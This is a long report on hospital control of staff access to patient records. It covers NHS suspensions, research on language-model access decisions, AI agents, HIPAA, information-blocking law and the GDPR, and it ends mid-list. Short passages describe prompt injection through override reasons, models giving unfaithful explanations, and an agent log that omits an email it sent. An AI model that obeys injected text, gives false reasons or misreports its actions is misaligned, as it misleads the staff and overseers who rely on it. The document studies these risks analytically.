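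Nottingham cleared at least 60% of the people who had opened the dead patients' records, so if it had suspended them all, most of the suspensions would have been mistakes. If the trust had waited until managers had interviewed people and a panel had checked the rotas, it would have suspended 48 people. It later cleared nine of them, so at least 19% of the suspensions would still have been mistakes, and some might have lasted 11 months instead of Mackey's "days or weeks". The interviews also took months, which is too long to wait if somebody is dangerous.

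The hospital could do a quicker check on the day of the flag, using the rota, the medicines chart and a telephone call to the ward. That would clear our nurse before anyone removed her from the shift. It wouldn't clear everyone who had a good reason to open a record, especially those who did so for reflective practice, but they could stay at work while the hospital asked further questions. The hospital could reserve immediate suspension for cases with signs of stalking, selling information or continued snooping.

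The check should also establish who was using the login. In another decision by the nursing regulator, NMC (2026), one charge was that a nurse had used a colleague's login on a ward computer to open a patient's record. In such a case, the colleague's name would appear in the log, and a hospital that suspended the person named there would suspend the colleague instead of the nurse.

Published cases of staff suspended under the September order and later cleared are hard to find. This is only weak evidence that trusts are suspending the right people, because the order is a few months old and trusts seldom publish individual outcomes. NHS England has pointed to one early success, in which the new approach helped to identify two ambulance staff who may have improperly opened the record of a man killed by a tiger at Yorkshire Wildlife Park. The trust was still investigating when NHS England announced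 this, so either of them may turn out to have had a legitimate reason.

Older figures count only the people trusts punished and leave out those they suspected and cleared. HSJ's *Hundreds sacked for snooping on patient records* reported more than 200 dismissals and about 2,000 other sanctions in five years. Eastern Eye gives 214 dismissals, 540 final written warnings and three suspensions at the 140 trusts that responded. The suspension figure presumably leaves out some people who were suspended during an investigation. About nine in ten of the people punished kept their jobs, but under the new order a trust would have to suspend all of them first.

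Suspension can also do lasting damage to someone who is later cleared. The Medical Protection Society, which supports around 450 doctors a year in disciplinary cases, has said that trusts often exclude doctors from work disproportionately and inconsistently, and that many don't follow the existing framework for handling cases fairly. Its medical director, Rob Hendry, said exclusion is isolating, can leave a doctor demotivated and deskilled whatever the investigation finds, and can disrupt patients' care. Hendry was speaking about disciplinary cases in general, and his organisation represents the accused. But if trusts already fail to follow a fair procedure when they have time, ordering them to act immediately is unlikely to help.

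The Royal College of Nursing (RCN), the nurses' union, has been less critical of the campaign. In July it told members that curiosity and concern are no excuse and that they should admit wrongdoing openly. It listed possible outcomes ranging from informal action by a manager to restricted system access and dismissal. The RCN gave this advice before the suspension order, so it cannot be read as support for the order.

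### The regulator's letter

In June, Arnold, the chief executive of the Information Commissioner's Office, called inappropriate access rare. On 12 November he wrote to over 200 senior health leaders across the UK, asking each for a personal assurance that their safeguards worked. They had to confirm that they control who can see records, detect suspicious access, make the rules clear to staff and investigate promptly. Any leader who had not reviewed these arrangements within six months had three months to do so.

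The ICO asked for "proportionate action" when unauthorised access occurs, and for appropriate action "where wrongdoing is established". NHS England wants suspension before anyone has established wrongdoing. A trust can follow both if it treats suspension as a precaution rather than a punishment, but it would struggle to call a suspension proportionate when one phone call could have settled the matter. Arnold has not publicly opposed the order on these grounds, and welcomed NHS England's November training as a positive step.

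Reports to the regulator seem to be rising. According to Eastern Eye, health bodies reported 1,445 cases between 2019 and 2025, or about 206 a year. By mid-October 2026, the regulator had received and assessed over 300 that year. Some of the increase is probably due to closer checking, since hospitals that search their logs after every widely reported incident will find more cases.

Prosecution remains rare. The regulator has prosecuted 16 healthcare staff in the past decade for unlawfully obtaining personal information, although the police can also bring cases. Mackey warned that snoopers "will be found out" and could get a criminal record. For most who are caught, the employer's decision will matter far more than a court's, which is another reason for the employer to check the facts carefully.

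### Letting patients see who looked

Some critics think NHS England has concentrated on punishment when it should give patients more information. medConfidential wants the NHS App to show patients everyone who has opened their records. It considers access proper if the employee could sit beside the patient's hospital bed and explain it, and the patient would let them carry on. The group writes that the Department of Health considered informing patients in 2024 but decided this would be too complex "technically and legally". medConfidential disputes the technical objection, and Norway's national portal already shows patients such a list. In England, patients can request the information under data protection law, but most would not think to ask unless they suspected something.

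Eastern Eye reports that more than 30 families and individuals affected by breaches want staff to complete a confirmation step before opening sensitive records, and want independent auditors to check the logs every quarter and publish the results. Norway's experience suggests that staff would soon click through the confirmation without thinking. Independent audits look more promising, particularly if the auditors also check whether hospitals were right to clear people and whether their logs are complete.

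Showing patients the log would help them spot snoopers the software had cleared, like the former husband in the Michigan example. It might also deter snooping without removing anyone from a ward. It would not have helped the patients who died in Nottingham, unless their families had been able to see the log. But patients would see many unfamiliar names, and some would complain about staff who had done nothing wrong.

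If a complaint counts as suspicion, this combined with the September order could get a nurse suspended over a patient's misunderstanding before anyone had looked at the rota. The patient in our example works at the hospital and might be alarmed to see that a colleague had opened her record in the middle of the night. The app would probably reassure her if it showed that the same colleague had given the night's medicines a few minutes later.

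## Language models that grant or refuse access

The software in the earlier cases followed rules or calculated scores. Researchers have also tested whether a language model, a program that learns from large amounts of text to predict the next word, could make the access decision itself and write a reason for it. A written reason could help our nurse see why the software refused her and point out the mistake, but only if it is the reason that led to the refusal.

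### A test on homework

Zisad (2026), in *LLMAC*, describes a research system that makes an access decision in three steps:

1. Software sends the model the user's identity, the action they want to take and the file they want to use, along with relevant facts, such as whether a student has already submitted the homework.
2. The model processes this text using patterns it learned in training.
3. It returns "allow" or "deny", with a sentence of explanation.

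Zisad trained Mistral 7B, a small language model, on a tenth of a dataset built from seven rules for managing a class. One rule lets a user grade homework only after at least two reviews. A program generated 10,000 requests, used the rules to label each one, and attached a reason.

LLMAC decided 98.5% of the test requests correctly. Role-based access control scored 14.5%, and a system in which each file's owner decides who may use it scored 27.5%. Attribute-based control, which applies rules to facts about the user, the file and the circumstances, scored 58.5%.

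None of the seven rules concerns health records, and the published examples are all about homework, reviews and grades. Patient records appear in an example of attribute-based control, where a doctor may open them only during working hours and on hospital premises. If a hospital applied this rule to nurses, those on the night shift could not open the records.

The comparison is also less impressive than it looks, because a program applying seven rules defined the correct answer to each request. An ordinary rule engine with the same rules and facts would have scored 100%.

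LLMAC made errors only on requests to replace homework, which it decided correctly 92.1% of the time. The published percentages are consistent with a test of 200 requests, of which the rules permitted 26 uploads and three replacements. If so, LLMAC allowed the uploads and refused everything else, including the three permitted replacements. A program could make the same decisions without checking any conditions.

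| Measure | LLMAC, as published | A program that allows uploads and refuses everything else |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Precision, averaged over "allow" and "deny" | 99.1% | 99.1% |
| Recall, averaged in the same way | 94.8% | 94.8% |
| F1, which combines the two | 96.8% | 96.8% |

The match does not prove that the model ignored the conditions, but the test could not have detected this if the model had done so. The score for role-based control is just as uninformative, because a program that allowed every request would also have scored 14.5%.

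### The same error rate in a hospital

At a million requests a day, an error rate of 1.5% would mean 15,000 wrong decisions a day, but wrongful refusals alone could be much more numerous. If the reconstruction above is right, LLMAC refused three of the 29 test requests that the rules permitted, or about 10%. Most of its test requests deserved a refusal, whereas 999,900 of every million requests in the hypothetical hospital group are proper. Refusing 10% of those would block about 100,000 proper requests a day.

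Both figures are only illustrations. A hospital would train the model on its own rules, and nobody knows whether those would be harder or easier for the model than rules about homework. Three errors are also too few for a reliable estimate, so even if hospital requests were like the homework requests, the true rate of wrongful refusal could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 27%.

Other tests do not fill the gap. *Can LLMs Make (Personalized) Access Control Decisions?* (2025) compared models' decisions with people's, but the decisions concerned smartphone app permissions. *Role-Conditioned Refusals* (2025) tested whether models follow role-based permissions. Its example of a failure is a model that correctly gives a clinician a medical summary but then gives it to an office clerk as well.

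Zisad leaves prompt injection to future work. In this attack, someone hides instructions to the model in the text it processes. In a hospital, an obvious place to try it would be the reason that staff type to override a refusal. The Norwegian systems accepted any text, but a model that evaluates the text could grant access to whoever writes the most persuasive excuse.

### Whether the written reason is the real one

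Researchers call an explanation faithful if it reflects what led the model to its decision, and plausible if it merely sounds right. LLMAC's published examples show little sign of faithfulness. In one, the model refuses to let a user grade homework on the grounds that it needs at least two reviews. The inputs shown contain only a user, an action and a file name, so the model had no review count to check, and the file name appears to include the words "reviewed twice".

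Another refusal gives the reason "Homework already submitted or user not the author", so the user has to guess which applies. The model produces its decision before its explanation, so the words of the explanation cannot have contributed to the decision. It learned both from the same training records, and could have learned which sentence usually accompanies a refusal without learning to check the condition it states.

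Larger models do better. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of similar questions, some of them about heart disease, diabetes and breast cancer. A model answered one question in a pair and explained its answer. Five other models then predicted its answer to the second question, with and without the explanation. If a model refuses our nurse because she is "not assigned to this ward", for instance, a faithful explanation should help an observer predict that it would admit a similar nurse who is assigned there. The researchers measured how much of the possible improvement the explanation delivered:

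gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raised accuracy from 80% to 86%, the gain would be 30%, because accuracy rose by 6 of the 20 percentage points it could have risen. The measured gains ranged from 11% to 37%. A model's own explanations also helped more than other models' explanations of the same answer, even when the other models were stronger. This suggests that a model has some information about itself that other models lack.

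However, between 5% and 15% of the explanations misled all five predictors. The leading models of the time were near the lower end (6.4% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 7.7% for GPT-5.2). In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car hit four men rather than swerve into four women. It said it followed a principle of not taking active measures, but it swerved when the researchers swapped the sexes. A hospital that relied on such explanations could tell a nurse that the rules applied equally to everyone when they did not.

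The evidence is worse for small models like LLMAC's. Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, inserted words into questions and checked whether the models' explanations mentioned the words that had changed their answers. For two models with eight billion parameters, about the size of LLMAC's, the correlation between a word's effect on the answer and its mention in the explanation was near zero. Training that rewarded models for mentioning only the influential words raised it to as much as 0.66. Ordinary training on labelled examples, the kind LLMAC used, taught the models to predict which words would change their answers, but they still struggled to mention those words in their explanations.

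*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) tested whether ten models could edit a text just enough to change their own decision about it. Each doubling in model size raised the success rate by about 12 percentage points. When models were asked to identify the key evidence first, their edits looked more like human reasoning but changed their decisions less often. A hospital that prompted a model this way could therefore display reasons for refusing access that are more convincing but less faithful to how the model decided.

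Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, used a test a hospital could copy. When a small model cited a missing fact as its reason for rejecting an option, Rastogi added the fact and asked again. In one group of three models, this changed the choice more often than adding an irrelevant sentence did, but a second group showed no clear effect. In a pilot, about 32% of the specific complaints were about facts already in the text. This would be like refusing our nurse access for having no shift on the ward, even though her rota was in the model's input.

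These experiments did not involve requests for patient records. Researchers also disagree about how to measure faithfulness. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that existing tests do not suit language models and that asking a model for an explanation may change its decision.

A rule engine avoids much of this uncertainty. *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026) gives the example of a nurse who asks to read an assigned patient's record. If the system has verified her login and she has a treatment relationship with the patient, a rule allows the request, the record opens and the system logs the access. If either condition is false and no other rule permits the request, the engine refuses it by default.

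The matching rule is the reason for the decision, so nobody has to estimate the reason, as they do with feature contributions. For a refusal, the engine can report which condition was false, though the data behind that report could be wrong. If nobody updated the staffing data when our nurse moved, the engine would correctly report that it had no treatment relationship on file, and she or her manager would know what to fix. A hospital that wants readable reasons could write one plain sentence for each condition instead of having a language model make the decision.

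### Checking the rules that people write

A hospital could also combine the two by letting a trained model decide and adding a small program that refuses anything on a list of absolute prohibitions. The model cannot overrule this program, so the protection depends entirely on how good the list is. *Auditing the Hand-Written Inputs of Learned Access Control* (Jalil Sarghaleh and Hazrati, October 2026) examines how often such lists are wrong.

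The researchers used five public access policies, each with a description in ordinary language and a set of formal rules. One researcher and three language models turned the descriptions into prohibitions. The language models did not see the formal rules. A program then checked every possible request, up to 794,250 for one policy, to see whether any prohibition blocked a request that the formal rules allowed.

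Even prohibitions that faithfully copied a sentence in the description were often wrong, including 16 of the researcher's 23 and 63 of the three models' 109. For example, one policy limited viewing invoices to the sales department, but a separate rule let auditors read them. In 97% of the wrongful refusals, a rule other than the one behind the prohibition permitted the request.

The same could easily happen to our nurse. Suppose a hospital's policy allows only nurses assigned to a ward to open its patients' records, but a later section on staffing also allows nurses who are covering a shift. If someone copies only the first rule onto the list, the program will refuse her even when the model would let her in. No error message would appear, because the program would be working as designed.

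The researchers also combined the lists with a trained model, though it was a set of decision trees, not a language model. The table shows the results for a policy on business documents.

| System | Forbidden requests allowed | Permitted requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 30% | 6% |
| Model with a checked list | 28% | 6% |
| Model with an unchecked list | 8% | 54% |

A hospital that measured only improper access would choose the unchecked list, which refuses more than half of the permitted requests. Used alone, the four unchecked lists would have refused between 16% and 78% of what the two policies with explicit restrictions permitted. Checking the prohibitions for all five policies took about a tenth of a second on a 2014 laptop, so a hospital with formal rules has little reason to skip this check.

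Of the 113 prohibitions that the language models wrote, 12 failed in the opposite way, by applying to no possible request. One of these covered registered private receivers in a system where no private receiver was registered. An administrator who saw such a prohibition on the list would think it protected something.

The paper also examined systems that learn rules from past decisions and use a model for requests the rules don't cover. In all 24 tests, the two most common methods for selecting rules kept only rules that refuse access. Permitted requests were rare in these policies, so the most frequent patterns were all refusals. In a hospital log, where nearly every access is permitted, the same methods might keep only rules that allow access.

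One of the five policies was for health care, but it was tiny, with only 1,008 possible requests. Seven of the researcher's eight prohibitions for it were wrong, mostly because of misreading. For instance, the sentence "The author of an item can read it" became a ban on anyone else reading the item. The study used no hospital logs, and five policies are too few to show how common these mistakes are.

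### AI agents that read records for staff

Hospitals already use language models to read records for staff. An AI agent is a model that can carry out several steps by itself, such as searching a record, reading the relevant notes and writing a summary. *Health systems scale AI agents*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that most hospital agents do administrative work, and that Mass General Brigham, a large Boston hospital group, had not broadly deployed autonomous clinical ones. *Health care's emerging risk* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports a survey of 250 American health leaders in which 28% said their organisations were using agents and another 44% said theirs were testing them. The survey was for Imprivata, which sells software for controlling agents.

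Duke University's hospitals in North Carolina have documented their system, Scout, in unusual detail. A clinician asks a question about one patient, and Scout searches the notes, test results and medicines, then answers with links to its sources. *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (Yeh, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports that 2,635 users completed 80,465 tasks in 11 months, covering 37,002 patients' records. In July 2026 Duke opened Scout to 8,306 doctors and other practitioners, but not to registered nurses, so our nurse would probably still have to read the record herself.

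Scout does not decide who may see a patient's record. Duke's security review found that an early, standalone version relied on the hospital's Epic record system for that decision and did not enforce access limits separately. The language model therefore plays no part in the decision, but any mistake in the user's permissions carries over to Scout. If a role lets someone open every record in the hospital, Scout can give them a summary of a neighbour's history in under a minute. The reviewers tried to extract data from other patients' records during a task and failed.

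Each Scout task is logged under one user and one patient, so a privacy officer can see who asked. The officer can also see the question, which may reveal more about the user's purpose than an ordinary log entry would. The links show which notes supported the answer, though Scout may have read others. The review also required independently verifiable logs, and Duke now sends the questions and answers to a separate logging system.

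*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) explains why a separate log matters. By default, an agent writes the only record of its actions. In the paper's example, the agent's log lists three emails, but an independent gateway that all messages must pass through recorded four. A privacy officer with only the agent's log could not discover the missing email.

The log can also record the wrong reader. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) warns that systems often record an agent's request as if the user had made it, and recommends credentials that identify both the agent and the user. Without them, if an agent working for our nurse opened a colleague's record by mistake, the log would show only that she had opened it. Okta's *Global CISO Insights 2026*, a supplier's survey that was not specific to health care, found that 21% of organisations gave agents shared credentials or accounts with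 broad permissions. With a shared account, the nurse's name might not appear in the log, and the privacy officer would not know whom to ask about the access.

Some agents read a copy of the records. *EHR-MCP* (2025) describes a hospital test in which the model searched a data warehouse that the hospital updated daily from the record system. A hospital that does this has to log access to the warehouse too, because the record system cannot log access to the copy. The copy may also be up to a day old, which could matter to a nurse who needs the time of the last dose.

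Suppliers describe stricter controls than these. Imprivata advertises a separate identity and role for each agent, credentials that expire quickly, and a way to cut off an agent's access immediately, but this doesn't show that hospitals have set up the product that way. An auditor quoted in IT Brew's *How to prepare for a healthcare AI audit* advises hospitals to keep documents showing how they configured their agents, which would let an investigator compare what an agent was allowed to read with what it did read.

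Such documents do not exist for agents that the hospital never approved. In Imprivata's survey, 72% of the leaders said AI tools or agents were being deployed without formal approval from their IT departments. Bettelheim describes a 2024 case in Ontario in which an AI note-taker joined a meeting of hospital doctors through an old calendar invitation. It transcribed their discussion of seven patients and emailed a summary to 65 people, some of whom no longer worked there. The note-taker did not need to open a patient's record, so the disclosure would not have appeared in the record system's audit log.

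## United States rules on access, logs and wrongful refusals

In the United States, an AI agent needs permission to read patient records, as a nurse does. The federal Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) wrote the Security Rule under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA). The rule requires hospitals to allow access only to people and "software programs" with access rights. Most of it is meant to keep the wrong people out. Separate rules on information blocking can make it unlawful to refuse someone a record without good reason.

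### What the Security Rule requires

eCFR's *Technical safeguards*, the government's online copy of the regulation, contains the duties on access, emergencies and logging. The HIPAA Journal's *Recent Employee Snooping Incidents Highlight Need for Access Controls and Alerts* quotes the duty to review activity.

| Duty | What the hospital must do | What the hospital can decide |
|---|---|---|
| Access control | Admit only people and programs with access rights, and give each user a unique name or number | Whether those rights depend on job role, ward or something else |
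| Emergency access | Have a procedure for getting necessary records in an emergency | Who may use it and who checks afterwards |
| Audit controls | Record and examine activity in its systems | Whether the log includes a reason for access |
| Activity review | Regularly review audit logs and access reports | How often, and how many accesses |

Break-glass access is one way to provide the emergency procedure. It might not help our nurse, because giving the night's medicines on an unfamiliar ward is routine work. If a hospital allowed overrides only in emergencies, it could satisfy this part of the rule and she could still be unable to open the record.

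The regulation sets no number for "regularly," so a hospital whose officers can review only a small share of its flags cannot tell from the rule whether that share is enough.

### Who needs which records

HIPAA's Privacy Rule adds the minimum-necessary standard, under which a hospital must make reasonable efforts to limit the information people use or disclose to what they need for their purpose. A requirement quoted in KFMC's *Technical Safeguards* connects the two rules by obliging hospitals to authorise access in a way consistent with the Privacy Rule.

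The standard does not apply when a health care provider requests a patient's information for treatment, or when someone discloses the information to a provider for that purpose. This exception doesn't cover staff who use records inside the hospital, so the hospital must still work out which groups need which kinds of information. It may decide that the doctors and nurses treating a patient need the whole record. HIPAA therefore gives the hospital no reason to refuse our nurse, and if its software does so, the cause is the hospital's own policy or its out-of-date staffing data.

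HHS had proposed another exception, for coordinating care, but dropped it in November 2026. According to National Law Review's *OCR Finalizes HIPAA Privacy Rule Changes*, public comments persuaded the department that the exception would make patients less confident that their information would stay private.

A cloud supplier that stores or handles patient information for a hospital is a business associate. The Security Rule binds it directly, so it needs its own access controls, emergency procedure and logs, and the hospital must have a contract with it that covers privacy and security. A supplier that runs only the login service may not be a business associate if it holds staff names, devices and locations but no patient information, even though a mistake in its risk scores could lock out every nurse in the building.

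Records from federally assisted addiction treatment programmes have extra protection under 42 CFR Part 2. A programme generally needs the patient's written consent before it discloses them to anyone outside, although one consent can now cover all future treatment. In a medical emergency, staff who cannot get consent may disclose the records without it, but they must write down who received the information, who disclosed it, when, and what the emergency was. A reviewer could then check the reason for access, whereas the Security Rule does not guarantee that there will be a recorded reason to check.

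### Two settlements over improper access

Memorial Healthcare System, which runs six hospitals in South Florida, paid $5.5 million in 2017 to settle a HIPAA case. HHS's *$5.5 million HIPAA settlement shines light on the importance of audit controls* (2017) reports that someone used the login of a former employee of an affiliated doctors' practice every day from April 2011 to April 2012, exposing the information of 80,000 people. In all, Memorial reported improper access or disclosure affecting 115,143 people, whose records included names, dates of birth and Social Security numbers.

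Memorial had policies on access, but no procedures for reviewing, changing or ending a user's rights. It also failed to review its logs regularly, although its own risk analyses had identified this problem from 2007 to 2012. Faegre Drinker's *Costly Failure to Safeguard Protected Health Information from Unauthorized Staff* reports that Memorial first reported two of its own employees and later found improper access by 12 users at affiliated practices.

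Anomaly detection could easily have missed the former employee's login, because an account in use every day soon looks normal. Checking logins against a list of current staff would have been simpler and better, but this person had worked for a separate practice, which would have had to tell Memorial about the departure. Although the settlement concerned its failure to review logs, Memorial said afterwards that it would "continue to vigorously monitor" access, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Memorial Healthcare Systems Agrees to $5.5 Million HIPAA Settlement*.

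HHS's *Yakima Valley Memorial Hospital in Washington settles breach that affected 419 people* (2023) reports that 23 security guards in the emergency department opened patients' records without a job-related purpose. They could see addresses, insurance details and some treatment notes. The login system would have found nothing wrong, because the guards were current employees using their own logins. A hospital does not need a statistical model to find out why a guard's login opened treatment notes at all.

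Yakima paid $240,000 and accepted two years of monitoring. Its agreement with HHS named one potential violation, a failure to put reasonable security policies and procedures in place, and was not an admission of liability. The hospital had to analyse its risks, tighten access between systems, and give HHS a list of its business associates with copies of their contracts. It also had to refuse access to any worker who had not signed a statement promising to follow the new policies. That is a sensible way to make people read them, but the hospital would have to refuse access to an agency nurse who arrived for a night shift without having signed.

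Both cases took about five years. Memorial reported its breach in April 2012 and settled in February 2017, while Yakima reported in February 2018 and settled in May 2023. Because both hospitals settled, no judge decided how much log review is enough.

Other hospitals kept logs without checking them. The HIPAA Journal lists an employee at Trios Health who read 570 patients' records over 41 months, and another at Chadron Community Hospital who read 700 over five years.

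### When refusing access is unlawful

On their own, settlements like these give a hospital a reason to refuse access whenever it is in doubt. The information-blocking rules under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 discourage such refusals. The *Enforcement Alert* (2025) from the HHS inspector general (OIG) and health technology office (ONC) defines information blocking as a practice likely to prevent, interfere with or materially discourage the access, exchange or use of electronic health information, unless the law requires the practice or an exception covers it.

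The definition is not limited to requests from other organisations, so it could in principle cover a hospital that refuses its own nurse access. But ONC's *Information Blocking* explains that a health care provider breaks the rules only if it knows the practice is unreasonable and likely to interfere with access. A hospital would not meet that test if nobody had noticed that its staffing data was out of date. Ignorance would be a much weaker defence if nurses had complained for months that the software refused everyone covering a shift and the hospital had done nothing.

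Developers of certified health software, and networks that exchange records, face a stricter test. ONC says they are also responsible if they should have known that a practice was likely to interfere with access to records. The law does not cover a company that sells only a login service. After a false alarm like Microsoft's in April 2025, the hospital might have to justify its blocking rule under this law, while the company that produced the wrong rating would not.

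An automated refusal can qualify for the security exception. In every case, eCFR's *Exceptions That Involve Not Fulfilling Requests* requires the practice to be directly related to protecting health information, tailored to a specific security risk, and applied consistently and without discrimination. The hospital must also meet the conditions in one column of this table.

| | The refusal follows a written security policy | No written policy applies |
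|---|---|---|
| Basis | Risks that the hospital, or someone acting for it, has identified and assessed | The particular facts of each case |
| Further test | The policy aligns with a recognised standard or best-practice guidance | The refusal is necessary, and no reasonable alternative would interfere less |
| Time limits | The policy sets objective timeframes for dealing with security incidents | None |

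Software that refuses a login in a fraction of a second is unlikely to have assessed the particular facts, so a hospital that blocks people automatically will almost certainly need the written policy. The duty to look for a less disruptive alternative appears only in the right-hand column, so a hospital with a written policy could block every medium-risk login without first showing that asking for a second proof of identity would be inadequate. It would still have to show that the block was tailored to a specific risk.

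A policy that limits nurses to their own wards might well pass. Refusing our nurse because of an out-of-date rota seems harder to justify as tailored to any risk. The time limits would not help her much either, since they concern security incidents and set no deadline for restoring access after a false alarm.

Warnings could also be a problem, because the definition covers practices that "materially discourage" access, and Vanderbilt's pop-up deterred some users. Hospitals could probably defend a warning that appears on every restricted record, but a random warning, as in the Vanderbilt game, would be harder to describe as consistent unless a regulator accepted that applying the same odds to everyone is enough.

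The security exception is still broad. ONC's *Information Blocking Exceptions* (2022) states that the exception is meant to cover all legitimate security practices and sets no maximum level of security. A hospital that fails to meet an exception does not automatically break the law, because officials then judge the practice on its facts.

Developers and networks risk penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Hospitals can instead lose Medicare money, through what the law calls disincentives. The inspector general gives priority to practices that harm patients or seriously impair a provider's ability to care for them, so a hospital that repeatedly locked out its night staff would face a greater risk of enforcement than one that delayed a clerk.

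There has been little enforcement so far. In February, ONC began sending letters telling some developers of record software that they did not conform to the rules, according to Alston & Bird (2026). Compliance Today (2026) reported in March that the inspector general had not publicly announced any enforcement action. By November, the inspector general had investigations under way, according to National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification*.

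ONC published new rules for health software in October 2026 but left its information blocking rules unchanged. It also declined to adopt wording clarifying that "access" and "use" include access and use by autonomous AI systems. Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026) notes that the existing rules still apply to automated technologies. A hospital that refuses records to a doctor's AI agent should therefore have a security reason, and should not assume that the law protects only access by people.

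### Explanations that the law does not require

The information-blocking rules sometimes require a reason for a refusal. To use the infeasibility exception, a hospital must explain in writing within ten business days why it cannot fulfill a request, which would be far too late for a patient who needs medicines that night. This exception could apply when the hospital's software cannot separate addiction treatment notes from the rest of a record. The security exception does not require a written explanation.

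A hospital may also have to record its reason for refusing access without having to tell anyone. Under the privacy exception, if a legal condition such as consent is missing and no written policy applies, the hospital must document which criteria were not met and why. An investigator could read that explanation later, but the person trying to open the patient record might see only a refusal.

HIPAA gives employees no general right to know why software refused them access or flagged them. It requires hospitals to punish staff who break their privacy rules, but does not require a hearing first or specify what evidence the employee may see. A nurse facing dismissal over a false flag would have to rely on her union contract, the hospital's own disciplinary policy or employment law, so her protection depends heavily on where she works.

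Patients have no general right to learn who opened their record inside the hospital. They can ask for a list of some disclosures to outsiders, but the hospital may leave out those made for treatment, payment and its own operations. Their right to copies of their information covers the records a hospital uses to make decisions about them, which do not normally include the audit log. European patients can make wider claims to log data.

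HHS tried to change this in 2011 by proposing access reports for patients, which prompted the Michigan researchers to look for reasons for access. Duffy (2013), in *Facilitating Patient and Administrator Analyses of Electronic Health Record Accesses*, built software to make such reports understandable and tested it on months of logs from Northwestern Memorial Hospital. The software could add explanations beside the entries and colour the entries by level of concern. The thesis describes the reports as a legal requirement, but they never went beyond a proposal.

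Hospitals and software companies objected to the cost and the work involved. In the same debate, Epic testified in 2013 against recording a reason for every access. In December 2018 HHS announced that it intended to withdraw the proposal. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine reviewed the department's planned HIPAA rules in the summer of 2026 and listed no replacement.

A patient who suspects a neighbour of reading her record can still complain to the hospital and ask it to check. Some hospitals may tell her what they find, but she cannot count on seeing the access log herself, and without it she may not know enough to complain.

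### The proposal to tighten the Security Rule

In January 2025 HHS proposed the first major update to the Security Rule in more than a decade. Fierce Healthcare's *Feds push back HIPAA security rule overhaul to July 2027* lists the proposal's main requirements: encryption, a second proof of identity at login, separation of networks, annual break-in tests by experts, and incident plans rehearsed every year. Hospitals would also have to get verification of their business associates' technical safeguards.

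Under one part of the proposal, an employer would have to notify certain connected organisations within 24 hours when a worker's access changes or ends. Memorial could have avoided most of a year of improper access if a practice had told it about a departing employee that quickly.

Requiring a second proof of identity might reduce wrongful lockouts as well as break-ins, but it could cause new refusals where ward staff have nothing convenient to carry as proof. The main requirements are about security, and none of those listed by Fierce Healthcare would require that a nurse be told why the software refused her access.

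HHS received nearly 5,000 comments. In December 2025 the College of Healthcare Information Management Executives, which represents hospital technology leaders, joined more than 100 health systems and other provider organisations in asking the department to withdraw the proposal. They argued that it would cost too much and leave too little time to comply. These organisations would have to pay for the changes, so their objection is predictable, but a small hospital could struggle to find the money and staff.

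The EHR Association, which represents software companies, points out in *HIPAA Security NPRM "Authoritative Sources"* (2026) that the proposal would require passwords to follow "current authoritative source recommendations" but does not name the sources. If two respected bodies gave different advice, a hospital could follow one and still not know whether it had complied.

HHS had planned to finish the rule in May 2026, but moved the date to July 2027 and reclassified the work from "final rule stage" to "long term actions". Davis Wright Tremaine expects the department to adopt only some of the changes, probably the less controversial ones. National Law Review's *Focus on Access to PHI*, published on 5 December 2026, reports that the department still forecasts July 2027 in its latest agenda.

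Several websites nevertheless describe the new Security Rule as final. They may be confusing it with the changes to the Privacy Rule that HHS published on 19 November 2026. National Law Review's *Department of Health and Human Services Finalizes Major HIPAA Privacy Rule Overhaul* warns that people have wrongly called those changes a "security" update. The dates add to the confusion, because organisations must comply with most of the Privacy Rule changes by 19 July 2027, the same month in which HHS hopes to finish the Security Rule. The Privacy Rule changes cut the time a hospital has to answer a patient's request for her records from 30 days to 15. They do not alter the Security Rule's requirements for access controls or logs.

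## European and British rules on automated decisions and access logs

Unlike HIPAA, the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) sometimes gives hospital staff a right to know why software refused them access. The GDPR covers the personal data a hospital holds about its staff, including rotas, login histories and risk scores, as well as data about patients, so a nurse can use it to challenge what software does with her data. Britain kept its own version of the law after leaving the EU and has since loosened its rules on automated decisions.

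### When software decides alone

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that software makes about people without human involvement. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the SCHUFA case, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, listed three conditions for Article 22 to apply. There must be a decision, it must rest solely on automated processing, and it must have legal effects for the person or affect them in a similarly significant way. The GDPR's examples are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment with no human involvement.

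A simple role rule that refuses a request is automated processing, even if it uses no statistics. Whether Article 22 applies to our nurse depends mostly on how badly the refusal affects her and whether anyone checked it. Rulings that apply Article 22 to staff access to patient records are hard to find, so the answers in this table are only likely.

| What happens to the nurse | Did software decide alone? | Is the effect on her significant? |
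|---|---|---|
| The access policy refuses her one record, and she overrides it | Yes | Probably not |
| The identity service locks her out for the rest of the shift | Yes | Possibly, especially if she loses pay or gets the blame for a missed dose |
| Monitoring software flags her, and a privacy officer checks the rota and closes the case | No | No |
| Her manager suspends her because of the flag and checks nothing | Arguably | Yes |

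Article 22 fits the nurse's problem poorly. If the access policy blocks her from a record for ten minutes, she loses very little, but her patient waits for medicines. The patient could try to use Article 22 herself, because the software also processed her data and a late dose can affect her more than a refused loan. The hospital would reply that the decision was about the nurse.

Where Article 22 does apply, the CJEU treats it as a prohibition, so a hospital can break it even if the nurse never complains. There are three exceptions:

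- The decision is necessary for a contract with the person. A hospital would struggle to show that it had to block the nurse if asking for a second proof of identity would have been enough.
- EU or national law authorises the decision and lays down safeguards. The GDPR's preamble mentions laws that keep a service secure and reliable, but a general duty to protect data probably does not amount to permission for automatic lockouts.
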